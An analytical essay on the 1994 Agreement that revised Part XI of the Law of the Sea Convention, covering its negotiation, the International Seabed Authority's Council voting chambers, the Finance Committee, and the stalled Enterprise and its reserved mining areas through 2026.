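Some developing countries had been trying to resolve the dispute for several years. Chile's delegate reminded the UN General Assembly that his country had called for changes to Part XI in 1986, and that the Group of 77 had offered in 1987 to talk to any interested state, whether or not it had signed the Convention. The Preparatory Commission was the wrong place for such talks because its job was to apply Part XI.

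UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar opened informal consultations on 19 July 1990. The United Nations account of their origin mentions a general shift towards market economies and a new spirit of international cooperation. The prospect of commercial seabed mining had also receded. Japan's delegate told the UN General Assembly that experts appointed by the Preparatory Commission did not expect commercial operations before 2010.

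Pérez de Cuéllar began with a small group of interested states and asked which parts of Part XI were keeping the industrial countries out. They identified nine subjects, but dropped the environment when it proved uncontroversial. The other eight, all complaints from the industrial side, formed the agenda: costs to members, the Enterprise, decision-making, the Review Conference, transfer of technology, production limits, the compensation fund for land-based producers, and the financial terms of contracts. A restricted *Background Paper concerning the difficulties raised at the last Informal Consultation* (1991) summarises the difficulties that "certain States" had with the Enterprise and with technology transfer, and carries a warning that it does not reflect the views of all sides.

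In 1992, under the new UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the consultations opened to every state. The Clinton administration began participating actively in the spring of 1993. That August, a group of delegates from developed and developing countries circulated an unsigned draft, which became known as the "boat paper" after the picture on its cover. Italy's delegate later said the 1994 Agreement derived from it.

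Guyana's ratification in November then set a deadline. Oxman dates the new urgency to 1993, when it became clear that the Convention would enter into force before the end of 1994. Both sides were under pressure, because developing states would soon have an institution they could not finance, and the industrial states would face an Authority operating under the unmodified Part XI. That Authority would be run without them and could be changed only through its members' procedures. The industrial states also wanted most of the rest of the Convention, especially its rules on navigation, to be legally secure.

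Three of the 15 rounds of consultations took place in 1994. The collected papers of the International Seabed Authority include a draft agreement of 26 May, a revision of 3 June and the Secretary-General's report of 9 June. Four years of talks had produced a text about five months before the deadline.

### An "implementation" agreement

Negotiators had to change a treaty that was not yet in force but that more than 60 states had already ratified, in many cases through their parliaments. A formal amendment would have reopened those decisions. The negotiators instead wrote a second treaty on how to implement the first. Brazil's delegate told the UN General Assembly that the word "implementation" was deliberate, because amending the text would have created legal and conceptual problems for many states.

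The work is done by five articles of the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

- Under Article 2, states must read the Agreement and Part XI as a single instrument, and where the two conflict the Agreement prevails.
- Article 4 ties the two together for newcomers. Any state ratifying the Convention after 28 July 1994 also accepts the Agreement, and no state can accept the Agreement without the Convention.
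- Article 5 deals with states that had already ratified. If such a state signed the Agreement under a simplified procedure and then did nothing, it became a party 12 months after adoption. To avoid this it had to object in writing.
- Article 6 sets the conditions for entry into force. Forty states had to consent, including at least seven of those that Resolution II associated with pioneer investment, and at least five of the seven had to be developed.
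- Article 7 brought the Agreement into use before that. From 16 November 1994 a state applied it provisionally if it had voted for its adoption or signed it, unless it gave notice that it would not.

Under Article 5, a state's silence counted as consent to the Agreement only if the state had signed it. A state that had ratified the Convention but never signed the Agreement formally remained a party to the 1982 version. The European Commission acknowledged that some states might continue to apply the old text. Article 7 reduced that risk by treating a vote for the Agreement in the General Assembly as an undertaking to apply the new rules within four months. Brazil and Mexico voted in favour but declined to apply the Agreement provisionally because their constitutions required further approval at home.

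Article 6 protected the developing states, which were giving up treaty rights to bring in the states that could mine. The Agreement would not enter into force unless at least five developed states among them joined, and provisional application would end if this condition remained unmet on 16 November 1998. The European Commission thought these terms were "satisfactory guarantees", but they protected only against a general refusal to join. Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all counted towards the five, so the condition could be met without the United States. The condition was met without it, and the Agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996. The United States had signed the Agreement two years earlier but has not ratified it.

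Iran's delegate pointed out at the time that the Agreement could enter into force with only five developed states. Mexico's delegate told the UN General Assembly that the revision of Part XI was "no guarantee that those countries will ratify" and that Mexico would not sign until their ratification looked more likely.

The Agreement also preserved access for companies that had never registered as pioneer investors. A consortium of such companies met the financial and technical tests for an exploration contract if its sponsoring state certified the same $30 million of spending, with at least a tenth of it on the site. The sponsoring state had to belong to the new system, at least provisionally. The Authority had to offer the consortium terms no less favourable than those of the registered pioneers. Russia, whose own investor had registered in 1987, complained that nobody intended to treat the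 two groups alike, citing its failed attempt to include a non-discriminatory approach to the $1 million annual fee. Oxman noted that Moscow had similarly explained its 1982 abstention as a protest against favours to American companies.

### The General Assembly debate

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none. Colombia, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Venezuela abstained, and Ecuador, which had never signed the Convention, did not vote. Indonesia's delegate, Hasjim Djalal, said on behalf of the Group of 77 that it "accepts and endorses" the text.

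Industrial states spoke openly about what they had obtained. Britain's delegate told the UN General Assembly that the Agreement answered the specific objections his government had raised in 1984. He added that it did not amend the wording of Part XI, but that its provisions would supersede the Part XI provisions it declared inapplicable. Japan's delegate welcomed lighter regulation and the removal of the annual fee for the years before commercial production.

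Several supporters were less comfortable with the word "implementation". Algeria's delegate referred to the "so-called implementation" of Part XI and said that some provisions altered its substance, but that realism had led his country to accept them. Poland's delegate said that the Agreement would "modify provisions of the Convention very seriously in some cases". Kenya's delegate said that the decision to reopen a settled package "was not easy for States such as mine, which had already ratified".

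Of the states that voted in favour, Iran criticised the Agreement most sharply. Its delegate told the UN General Assembly that the common heritage principle was to be put into effect mainly through an Enterprise able to mine independently, and that the Agreement had "deprived" the Enterprise of the money and preferences it would need. He said he could hardly imagine the Enterprise competing. Cuba, which mines nickel on land, regretted losing some of the protection that Part XI had given land-based producers. It voted in favour because, it said, "this is not the time to weigh the advantages and disadvantages".

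Russia's delegate raised the opposite objection, arguing that the common heritage principle left seabed minerals open to all states on an equal footing, so no group of states could claim control over the activities of others. Djalal rejected this before the vote, saying that the Group of 77 believed mining could take place only within the Convention and the Agreement.

### A rescue or a surrender

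Defenders of the Agreement consider the Convention as a whole. In 1982 developing countries had won a great deal unrelated to nodules, above all the 200-mile zone in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. Namibia's delegate told the UN General Assembly that foreign trawlers had plundered his country's waters before independence, and that Namibia had claimed such a zone as soon as it could. These rights were more secure in a treaty that the maritime powers had also joined. Austria's delegate had long warned that without the major industrial countries the Convention "would remain a mere torso". The delegate of Jamaica, which was to host the Authority, argued that a treaty designed for mankind "must secure the universal participation of mankind".

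On this view, the developing states gave up claims that had little present value. Mining would not begin for 15 years or more, so there was no production to limit, no revenue to share and no Enterprise mine to equip. In return, they avoided costs they could not afford, and the UN's regular budget would cover the Authority's first expenses. The common heritage principle, the Authority and the Enterprise all remained in the treaty. The industrial states also made a concession by accepting an international regulator that some of them had spent a decade bypassing.

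Those who call the Agreement a surrender can point to the talks' agenda, which started from the industrial states' complaints. The talks ended with changes on all eight remaining subjects. Oxman, who had served in the American delegation to the conference, went through the objections of 1982 and matched each to a provision of the new Agreement. States that had kept to the 1982 bargain made concessions to states that had rejected it, before the latter had promised to ratify anything. Sri Lanka's delegate told the UN General Assembly that the flexibility of the Group of 77 "must be matched by a similar commitment" from the developed countries to share marine science and technology, but the Agreement contains no obligation that strong.

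How much the end of the Cold War contributed to the renegotiation is less clear than is usually assumed. The Soviet Union had never been a dependable ally of the developing countries on seabed issues. It voted with the West against the 1969 moratorium, abstained in the 1982 vote on the Convention and registered a mine site of its own. According to Chile, the Group of 77 had offered to talk two years before the Berlin Wall fell. But after 1989 few governments were still prepared to defend the ideas behind Part XI, such as a state-run mining company and production quotas, and the Agreement's preamble cites "market-oriented approaches" as a reason for the revision.

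On balance, the record suggests that the renegotiation saved the Convention by weakening Part XI, and that the developing states had little choice about what they conceded. They could still have refused, let the 1982 text take effect and waited for metal prices to recover, when undisputed title to a mine site would have been worth more to the companies. That would have meant paying for an idle Authority for years, with the rest of the Convention in doubt. The agreement they accepted was weak in its timing, because they gave up their rights permanently when low metal prices and the distant prospect of mining made those rights look almost worthless.

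## The voting chambers created in 1994

Developing states could still expect about two-thirds of the Council's 36 seats after 1994. Section 3 of the 1994 Agreement's Annex lowered the majority that the Council needs on many subjects, but it also divided most of the members into voting groups called chambers, any of which can stop a decision that every other member supports. Other sections of the Annex made the Assembly dependent on the Council's proposals, gave a new Finance Committee power over spending and abolished the Review Conference.

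### Who sits in which chamber

Paragraph 15 of Section 3 keeps the five categories of seat from the 1982 Convention, and paragraph 9 turns them into four chambers.

The four consumers, the four investors and the four exporters each form a chamber. The fourth chamber combines the six developing states elected under paragraph 15(d) to represent special interests with every developing state among the 18 members elected by geography under paragraph 15(e).

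Each state votes in at most one chamber. India holds an investor seat, so it does not count towards the developing states' chamber. A developed state with a geographical seat belongs to no chamber.

The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) shows that the categories themselves changed little. The consumers' threshold of 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports is now measured by value, and the list of special interests now includes island states. The investors no longer have to include an Eastern European state, so that region is guaranteed two Council seats instead of three.

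Before each election the Assembly has to list the states that qualify for the first four categories. Wolfrum pointed out that the definitions were open to dispute, because the 2 per cent could refer to any single metal or to an average of them all, and the treaty gave no figure for a "major" exporter. For the 2026 election, the International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) listed 28 potential consumers, 17 potential investors and 24 potential exporters. Counting China, developing countries make up 12 of the consumers, three of the investors (China, Cuba and India) and 16 of the exporters.

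Under paragraph 10, each of these groups nominates exactly as many candidates as it has seats, which settled the old dispute over whether the Assembly could choose among them. If too many states want a seat, they take turns on terms the group sets. When the Assembly filled half the Council in July 2026, the International Seabed Authority (2026) recorded that France and Germany would each lend its investor seat to the Netherlands for one year of a four-year term. The Agreement has no rule for resolving disagreements within a group. If the exporters voted on their nominations, the developing states on the list could claim all four seats, but Australia and Canada hold two.

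A 1996 understanding divides the seats of the whole Council among the regions: 10 for Africa, nine for Asia-Pacific, eight for Western Europe and others, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for Eastern Europe. These add up to 37, but the Council has only 36 seats, so the regions other than Eastern Europe take turns giving one up. The region that gives up a seat can still send a state to speak without voting, as France did in 2010, Brazil in 2013 and South Africa in 2015, according to the International Seabed Authority (2023). In 2026 Eastern Europe fills only two of its three seats, so the other four regions have their full number.

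### The two tests in paragraph 5

Consensus is the general rule in all the Authority's organs, and the Council may put off a vote if it thinks more negotiation could lead to consensus. When the Council votes, procedural questions need a simple majority, while substantive questions have to pass two tests.

1. At least two-thirds of the members present and voting must support it.
2. No chamber may have a majority opposed to it.

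If Y members vote in favour and N against, and N_c of the votes against come from a chamber with M_c members, the proposal passes only if:

Y ≥ 2N, and N_c ≤ M_c ÷ 2 in every chamber

If 33 members vote for a proposal and three investors vote against it, the proposal has 92 per cent of the vote and easily passes the first test. It still fails, because three of the four investors are a majority of their chamber. It would pass if one of the three abstained or voted for it, because two of the four investors are not a majority.

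Paragraph 5 does not specify whether a chamber's majority means a majority of its members or of those who vote. Wolfrum and Oxman both say it takes three votes to block a proposal in a four-member chamber, which fits the first reading. If only the votes cast count, two investors could block a proposal by outvoting a third while the fourth was absent.

Paragraph 5 also omits the 1982 condition that a decision of substance needs the support of a majority of all Council members. Paragraph 8 repealed the clauses that contained this condition, although Wolfrum wrote as though it had survived. Without the condition, 13 votes could carry a decision if only the quorum of 19 members were present.

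The chambers have no role in decisions that the Convention requires the Council to make by consensus, such as adopting mining regulations. A single Council member can still block these decisions.

### Blocking votes on the 2026 Council

The membership published in the International Seabed Authority's *The Council* gives the following count for 2026.

| Group | Members | Votes needed to block as a chamber |
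|---|---|---|
| Consumers: China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 4 | 3 |
| Investors: France, Germany, India, South Korea | 4 | 3 |
| Exporters: Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states: six for special interests, 14 by geography | 20 | 11 |
| In no chamber: Norway, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom | 4 | No chamber block |

If all 36 members vote, any 13 can also block a proposal by denying it a two-thirds majority. This is the only way the four European states without a chamber can block one, and they would need nine allies to do it. If they alone opposed a proposal, it would pass by 32 votes to four, although three investors could have stopped it. Their position has little to do with how much they have at stake. The United Kingdom is on the Authority's lists of potential consumers, investors and exporters, but it holds a geographical seat.

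The developing-country chamber needs 10 votes to block a decision when it has 18 or 19 members, and 11 when it has 20 or 21. Wolfrum noted that the US president's message to the Senate on the Agreement also put the number at 11.

Oxman expected the major industrial states to control both the consumer and the investor chambers, but Wolfrum observed in 1995 that neither chamber had to consist of industrialised states and that developing countries might well qualify as investors. In 2026 Western states and Japan hold two of the four seats in each of the three small chambers, one short of the three votes needed to block a decision. South Korea, also an industrial economy, is the most likely to supply the third.

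### The seat reserved for the United States

The 1982 Convention guaranteed a consumer seat to whichever state was the largest consumer of the metals at the time. Under the 1994 Agreement, the seat goes to the state that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day the Convention entered into force, if that state wants it. That state was the United States, which keeps its claim even if another country's economy overtakes its own. Wolfrum compared this to permanent membership of the UN Security Council. The Eastern European consumer seat is less secure for Russia because it goes to the region's largest economy, with no date specified.

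The United States was a provisional member of the Authority in its first years, with the same rights as other members, but the Agreement did not allow that status to last beyond 16 November 1998. The United States has not joined the Convention since, so it does not hold the seat. Italy was re-elected as a consumer in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give up its place if the United States became a member of the Authority.

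The seat would give the United States one of the three votes needed to block a decision on an ordinary question of substance. If it replaced Italy on the 2026 Council, it would need the support of two of China, Japan and Russia. American supporters of the treaty have sometimes overstated this power. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, part of a website that collects arguments on both sides, quotes Ken Adelman, who had lobbied allies against the Convention for the Reagan administration. After changing his mind, he wrote that the United States would have a permanent seat "and thus has veto power".

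Mining rules, revenue-sharing rules and amendments to Part XI all need consensus. The 1994 Agreement also left in place the rule that the higher threshold applies when members disagree about which one governs, so a simple majority cannot relabel a question of substance as one of procedure. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* presents the contrary argument, made by opponents of accession, that consensus applies only to mining rules and that a simple majority could relabel questions in this way.

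Oxman argued that the power to block decisions also helps a state get the decisions it wants, because others will negotiate with anyone who can stop them. The argument is sound, but it applies to every state that can gather enough votes to block a decision, including China and India.

### The Assembly and the Finance Committee

The 1982 Convention gave the Assembly the power to set the Authority's general policies, but the 1994 Agreement requires it to do so "in collaboration with the Council". Under paragraph 4, the Assembly can also act only on the Council's recommendation on any matter over which the Council has authority too, and on every administrative, budgetary or financial question. If the Assembly disagrees with a recommendation, it must return it for the Council to reconsider in the light of the Assembly's views.

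The United States had asked for a similar rule on the budget in April 1982 and failed to get it. Under the 1994 rule, the Assembly can reject a proposal repeatedly but cannot adopt its own. The Agreement has no provision for what happens if the Council sends the same recommendation back.

Developing states still hold a majority in the Assembly. The Authority's regional lists for 2026 include 171 member states, of which 124 belong to the African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups. Excluding Japan, South Korea and Cyprus leaves 121, which is more than the 114 needed for a two-thirds majority of the full membership. On most important matters, however, these states can use their Assembly votes only to accept or reject what the Council has already approved, and three members of a small chamber can block the Council's approval.

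Financial decisions must also go through a Finance Committee, which Section 9 of the Annex creates. The Assembly elects its 15 members, no two from the same state. Consumers, investors, exporters and the special-interest states each have at least one member. The five largest contributors to the administrative budget also have guaranteed places until the Authority can fund itself. The Committee decides questions of substance by consensus, so any member can hold up a recommendation.

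Two sections of the Annex differ on how far the Finance Committee binds the other organs. Under Section 3, decisions with financial implications "shall be based on" the Committee's recommendations, while Section 9 requires the Assembly and Council only to take them into account. Wolfrum relied on the stronger wording and concluded that the Committee held the real power over financial questions. UNCLOS Debate reports that the United States' guaranteed seat on the Committee, and the effective veto over the budget that came with it, mattered in the Clinton administration's decision to support the treaty.

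Developing states on the Finance Committee have the same power to object as the large contributors, but it is less useful to them because a veto over spending mostly helps states that want the Authority to spend less. The large contributors' guaranteed seats would lapse once the Authority had enough income of its own, but the consensus rule would remain.

### The end of the Review Conference

Section 4 of the Annex abolishes the Review Conference, the only body in which developing states might have changed the mining system with their own votes. The Assembly may now review the system at any time, without waiting 15 years from the start of mining, but only if the Council recommends it. That recommendation is a question of substance, so three investor states could prevent a review.

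Any amendment to the seabed regime has to follow the ordinary procedure, which requires consensus in the Council and approval by the Assembly. Assuming that the United States would join and take its seat on the Council, Oxman concluded that nobody could amend the regime without American consent. Until it joins, the United States cannot block an amendment, though any of the 36 Council members can.

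| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most Council decisions of substance | Two-thirds or three-fourths, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, with no chamber opposed |
| Votes that block, if all 36 vote | 13 or 10, from any members | 13 from any members, three in a small chamber, or a majority of the developing chamber |
| Mining regulations and revenue-sharing rules | Consensus | Consensus |
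| Guaranteed consumer seat | The largest consumer at the time | The United States, if it joins |
| Places certain for Eastern Europe | Three | Two |
| General policies | The Assembly | The Assembly in collaboration with the Council |
| Budget | Three-fourths of the Council, then the Assembly | Consensus in the Finance Committee, then the Council and the Assembly |
| Amendments to Part XI | Consensus in the Council, or three-fourths of the parties after a Review Conference | Consensus in the Council, then the Assembly |
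| Votes in the Legal and Technical Commission | No agreed rule | Simple majority |

The Commission decides by simple majority, so most of its experts can easily outvote a minority on mining applications. Wolfrum explained this rule as a way to stop a few dissenting experts from holding up mining. The Council votes on these applications under a separate rule in paragraph 11.

### The American draft of 1970

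The idea of voting by chambers appeared more than two decades before the 1994 Agreement adopted it. In August 1970 the Nixon administration presented a draft treaty to the UN's Sea-Bed Committee, under which an international agency would license mining and collect revenue. The *Ocean Resources Under Ocean Floor Supplemental Report* (1971) contains the text. The agency's council would have had 24 members in two categories: the six developed states with the highest gross national product, and 18 states elected by the Assembly, at least 12 of them developing countries.

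Article 38 of the draft required a majority of the whole council and a majority in each category. A decision therefore needed four of the six rich states and ten of the other 18, so three of the six or nine of the 18 could block it. An abstention had the same effect as a vote against, because only approvals counted.

The 1994 rule is milder in that respect, since members of a chamber must actively vote no. In other ways it gave small groups more blocking power than the United States had asked for in 1970. Three states out of 24 could have blocked a decision under the 1970 draft, while three out of 36 can do so under the Agreement if they belong to the same small chamber, and there are three such chambers. The draft gave the richest states a group veto because of their wealth, whereas the Agreement gives one to states with an economic interest in the metals or in mining them, which include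 Chile and India as well as Germany. The draft would have updated its list of rich states before every regular session of the Assembly, so it did not tie a seat for the United States to a fixed date.

According to Resources' *draft sea bed convention*, written soon afterwards, many developing countries suspected American motives and feared that they would be "receiving charity" while advanced states kept the seabed for themselves. The American ambassador, Christopher Phillips, acknowledged a complaint that the draft stressed distributing revenue over participation in exploration and mining. The draft did promise to devote the agency's net income mainly to the economic advancement of developing countries. In 1994 those countries accepted a similar voting method in return for a looser promise that the Authority would share its benefits equitably.

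### Whether the developing states gained a block

Wolfrum defended the new system. No group can now win a vote on a question of substance if a majority of another group opposes it, so the groups have to cooperate. He thought this suited a common heritage that states administer as trustees for everyone, and that rules work better when the states they affect have endorsed them. According to him, developing countries had already accepted parity between groups elsewhere. For example, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, divided 1,800 votes equally between Western industrial states, oil exporters and other developing countries. In the Authority, the developing states also had their own chamber, with the same right to block decisions as the other three.

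The developing chamber seems to give developing states little extra power to block decisions. They hold 24 seats on the 2026 Council, counting China but not South Korea, with 20 in the developing chamber and four in the others. Under the 1982 rules, any 13 of the 24 could have blocked a two-thirds decision. Now 11 of the 20 can, which is two fewer votes but almost the same share of members (55 per cent instead of 54). Blocking has become slightly harder on subjects that used to need three-fourths, such as the budget, because ten votes were enough under the 1982 rules.

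The developing chamber's veto also changes the result only in a narrow range of cases. If 13 or more members vote against a proposal, it fails the two-thirds test anyway. With 11 votes against, all from the chamber, the veto matters only if at least 22 members vote in favour. With 12 against, it matters only if the other 24 all vote in favour. A veto by three investors can defeat a proposal with 33 supporters. The chamber veto therefore added little to the blocking power developing states already had through their numbers, but it gave the small chambers a power that four states could never have had by numbers alone.

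Wolfrum's claim about cooperation is better supported. Before 1994, a united group of 24 could have passed any two-thirds decision without help. On the 2026 Council, the group would also need at least one of Italy, Japan and Russia, and at least one of France, Germany and South Korea, not to vote against the proposal. The exporters' chamber could not block the proposal, because Chile and South Africa hold half of its seats.

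The new rule can make it easier to pass decisions that used to require a three-fourths majority. Suppose the 24 developing countries vote in favour, Russia and South Korea abstain, and the remaining ten members vote against. The proposal passes under the 1994 rule, with 71 per cent of the vote and no chamber opposed. Under the 1982 rule, it would have failed because it needed 26 votes. This outcome depends on China and India voting with the rest of the developing world, although their interests as a consumer and an investor may well give them reason to vote differently.

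Within the Council, the chambers reduced the power of a united group of developing states less than the three-vote veto suggests, at least with the 2026 membership. Developing states lost more power in the Assembly and at the Review Conference. They could have used their numbers to act in both without other states' agreement, but the 1994 Agreement made action in either depend on the Council, where they need that agreement.

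## The Enterprise and the reserved mining areas

The 1982 Convention offered developing states the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, as well as votes. In 2026 the Enterprise consists of two people in the Secretariat. Foreign-owned companies sponsored by small developing states are exploring some of the sites originally meant for it.

### The company planned in 1982

Under Article 170 of the Convention, the Enterprise would mine, transport, process and sell seabed minerals. It would run its own operations but have to follow the Assembly's general policies and the Council's directives. The International Seabed Authority's *Considerations relating to a proposal by the Government of Poland* (2018) describes a Governing Board of 15 members and a Director-General, all elected by the Assembly. Developing states would therefore have had most of the votes for the board of a company that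 industrial states would largely have financed.

Article 11 of Annex IV to the Convention entitled the Enterprise to enough money to explore and mine one site, process and market the metals, and cover its first administrative expenses. Members would lend half the sum interest-free and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing of the other half, each in proportion to its share of the UN's regular budget. For a mine costing $1 billion, a state that paid 25 per cent of the UN budget, as the United States then did, would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million.

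The Enterprise would have had to finance any later mines itself. For up to ten years after production began, the Assembly would have exempted it from the payments that other miners owed the Authority, to help it become self-supporting. Contractors would also have had to give it access to their technology.

Under the parallel system, the Enterprise would get its sites from its competitors, because each applicant had to offer two sites and give up one. Article 8 of Annex III required the two sites to have equal estimated commercial value, and the applicant had to submit its survey data on both before the Authority chose which one to reserve. Since the applicant did not know which site it would lose, it had good reason to divide the area evenly. However, the Authority had to choose based largely on the applicant's own data.

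Reserving sites has worked better than any other part of the 1982 plan, probably because it cost the member states nothing. In March 2024 the "site bank" still held 839,218 square kilometres of nodule deposits, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Draft Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2024). That area is slightly larger than Namibia.

The Authority's later rules for two other kinds of deposit, cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains and sulphides around hot springs, let an applicant keep the whole area if it offers the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture. The stake must be at least 20 per cent, half of it free of charge. Eleven contractors have chosen this option, so the Enterprise has a claim to a share in any mines they open, though they may never open any. Nodule applicants did not have this choice in July 2013, when the Council asked its experts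 to consider aligning the three sets of rules (International Seabed Authority, 2013).

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

Section 2 of the 1994 Annex kept the Enterprise but removed its financing and most of its privileges.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the first mine | Members lend half and guarantee loans for the rest | Members have no duty to finance any mine |
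| First operations | The Enterprise could mine on its own | Joint ventures only |
| Management | Its own board and Director-General | Secretariat staff under an interim Director-General, until the Council makes it independent |
| Obligations | Special treatment in several respects | The same obligations as a contractor |
| Reserved areas | For the Enterprise or developing states | The contractor that gave up a site has first refusal on a joint venture there, and may eventually apply for the site itself |

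The Council must consider making the Enterprise independent when it approves anyone else's plan to mine commercially or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. If joint ventures with the Enterprise accord with "sound commercial principles", a phrase neither treaty defines, the Council must issue a directive making the Enterprise independent. Issuing the directive is a question of substance, so three of the four investor states on the Council could block it, even though the Enterprise might compete with their contractors.

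The Enterprise can accept voluntary contributions in the meantime. Its own income would in theory be its most dependable source of money, but the International Seabed Authority points out that it can have none until it has concluded a joint venture. It therefore needs a partner before it has any capital, and its main asset is the reserved areas. The right of first refusal makes even these harder to offer to a partner, because a company could spend years preparing a proposal for a site and then lose the site to the contractor that originally gave it up.

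The contractor that contributed a reserved site can also apply to work there without waiting for a joint venture proposal if the Enterprise has not applied within 15 years, but it must offer in good faith to include the Enterprise as a partner. The 15 years run from the day the Enterprise becomes independent or the day the site was reserved, whichever is later. Since the Enterprise is not yet independent, the natural reading is that no contractor can reclaim a site this way yet.

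Developing states, or companies they sponsor, can apply for a reserved area once the Enterprise says it does not intend to work there. They can also apply if the Enterprise has not decided within six months of learning of their interest. If it reports that it is discussing a joint venture, it has another year to decide. Delay in setting up the Enterprise has therefore kept the reserved areas from the contractors that gave them up, but has left them open to any company sponsored by a developing state.

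### The Nautilus and Polish proposals

In October 2012 Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture to develop eight reserved blocks in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule belt of the Pacific. Contractors from Belgium, the United Kingdom, Russia and China had contributed the blocks. The International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013) sets out the terms. Nautilus would spend about $550,000 over three years on a resource estimate, a financial model and a business proposal, and would pay the Authority $100,000 a year for the right to explore. Under the draft, the two sides would negotiate their shares later. If a contractor used its right of first refusal, it would have to repay Nautilus three times what Nautilus had spent.

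The Council considered the offer in July 2013 and concluded that it was "premature" for the Enterprise to function independently. The International Seabed Authority's *ISA council considers secretariat note regulatory framework nodules exploitation* also records the Council's view that the proposal should no longer hold up applications for reserved areas from developing countries and other qualified applicants. Talks about a joint venture could thus delay applications from the states that the reserved areas were supposed to help.

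Poland made the next approach in April 2018. It wanted to spend 15 years exploring a reserved area for cobalt-rich crusts, at its own expense and risk. The Secretary-General appointed Eden Charles, a lawyer and diplomat from Trinidad and Tobago, to negotiate for the Enterprise, and two days of talks in December produced a draft. *Letter dated 17 December 2018 from the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (Charles, 2019) has the draft attached, with the points still in dispute in brackets.

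Poland would hold 95 per cent of the venture and the Authority 5 per cent, though this clause was still in brackets. The company would be registered in Poland under Polish law, and Poland would appoint four of the five members of its supervisory board and two of its three managers. The Enterprise could share survey results only with Poland's consent. If the venture failed, Poland would have an exclusive right, for two years after the negotiations ended, to apply for the same site together with a developing state.

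Poland was offering to pay for everything and the site's value was unproven, so a small free stake was defensible. But it was a quarter of the minimum that the Authority's rules require from a contractor that offers a stake instead of a site. The Enterprise would also have had little say in management and no clear right to learn Poland's research methods, although developing states had originally wanted an international mining company partly to gain experience and technology.

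When the Council debated the draft in February 2019, Japan asked how much liability the Enterprise would bear, and China said there were no clear rules on its share, the applicable law or the settlement of disputes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 28 February 2019* (2019). The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation attending as an observer, questioned the 95-to-5 split. The African Group objected to an individually negotiated contract and wanted the venture to follow the standard terms for contractors, but it also proposed giving the negotiators more time.

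The talks then stalled. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 July 2019* (2019), the African Group asked in July what Poland had done to resume the talks, and Poland replied that the final rules governing the Enterprise would influence its decisions. The Enterprise still had no joint venture in May 2026.

### The interim Director-General

For almost eleven years the Enterprise had no interim Director-General, although the 1994 Agreement requires one. The last appointment expired in March 2013, and in 2017 the Assembly decided that it did not need to fill the post. The Agreement requires the interim head to come from the staff of the International Seabed Authority, but the Secretariat was very small, and the Authority warned that someone who reported to the Secretary-General could have a conflict of interest when acting for the Enterprise.

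The vacancy mattered because the Council was negotiating the rules for commercial mining, which would bind the Enterprise as well as its competitors. In February 2019, Fiji, India, Jamaica and Argentina called for an appointment without delay. That July, Norway considered an appointment premature until the costs were clear, and Italy and Mexico also advised waiting. Jamaica answered that the Council still had to meet its obligations despite its past inaction. Developing states mostly wanted the post filled, but they did not all agree on when to fill it or how to pay for it.

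The Council finally created a separate post in March 2023 and capped its cost at $641,301 for 2023 and 2024, including an assistant, travel and office space (International Seabed Authority, 2023). Charles took up the post on 20 January 2024.

By May 2026 he had one research assistant. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026) describes "very encouraging" talks with an unnamed entity about joint ventures that could cover all stages from exploration to selling the metals. The partner would provide money and technology, and the Enterprise would contribute reserved areas. Some potential partners were still reluctant because the Council had not adopted rules for commercial mining.

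Low metal prices no longer explain the lack of progress as easily as they did in 1994. Copper averaged $13,012 a ton in January 2026, well above any level of the previous decade, and nickel was close to $18,000. But interest in mining now also threatens the reserved areas, the Enterprise's only substantial asset. Companies have applied for mining rights outside the Convention in areas that include about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, equal to nearly a tenth of the area of the nodule sites in the bank in 2024.

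The Council did not adopt the mining rules at its July 2026 meeting and postponed further negotiations until March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Enterprise is therefore very likely to begin 2027 as part of the Secretariat.

### Sponsorship by Nauru and Tonga

In 2008 two companies sponsored by Pacific island states became the first to apply for reserved areas. They were Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), sponsored by Tonga. NORI received its exploration contract in 2011 and TOML in 2012, each for about 75,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone.

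Nauru, with a population of roughly 12,000, told the Authority in 2010 that it did not have the money or technical capacity to mine. It could take part only by working with private companies, much as other developing countries rely on foreign investment. It also feared that damage caused by its contractor could leave it with liabilities far beyond its means. The Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion.

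The Chamber replied in February 2011 that a sponsoring state must take reasonable steps, including adopting suitable laws, to make its contractor comply. A state that does so is not liable for damage the contractor causes. This made sponsorship affordable for a state like Nauru, but the Chamber refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries. It feared that companies would register in "sponsoring States of convenience", as shipowners do when they choose a flag for its light regulation. Egede and Charles quote its view that sponsorship serves all states' common interest in applying the common heritage principle properly.

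Neither company belongs to its sponsoring state. TOML was a subsidiary of Nautilus, which already had access to a reserved area through Tonga when it proposed its joint venture with the Enterprise. After Nautilus collapsed in 2019, another Canadian company, DeepGreen, bought TOML. DeepGreen, which also owned NORI, became The Metals Company in 2021. Both contractors are still its subsidiaries, Mongabay reports, and in July 2026 the Council extended NORI's contract by five years, even though another of the company's subsidiaries was seeking American permits for many of the same areas.

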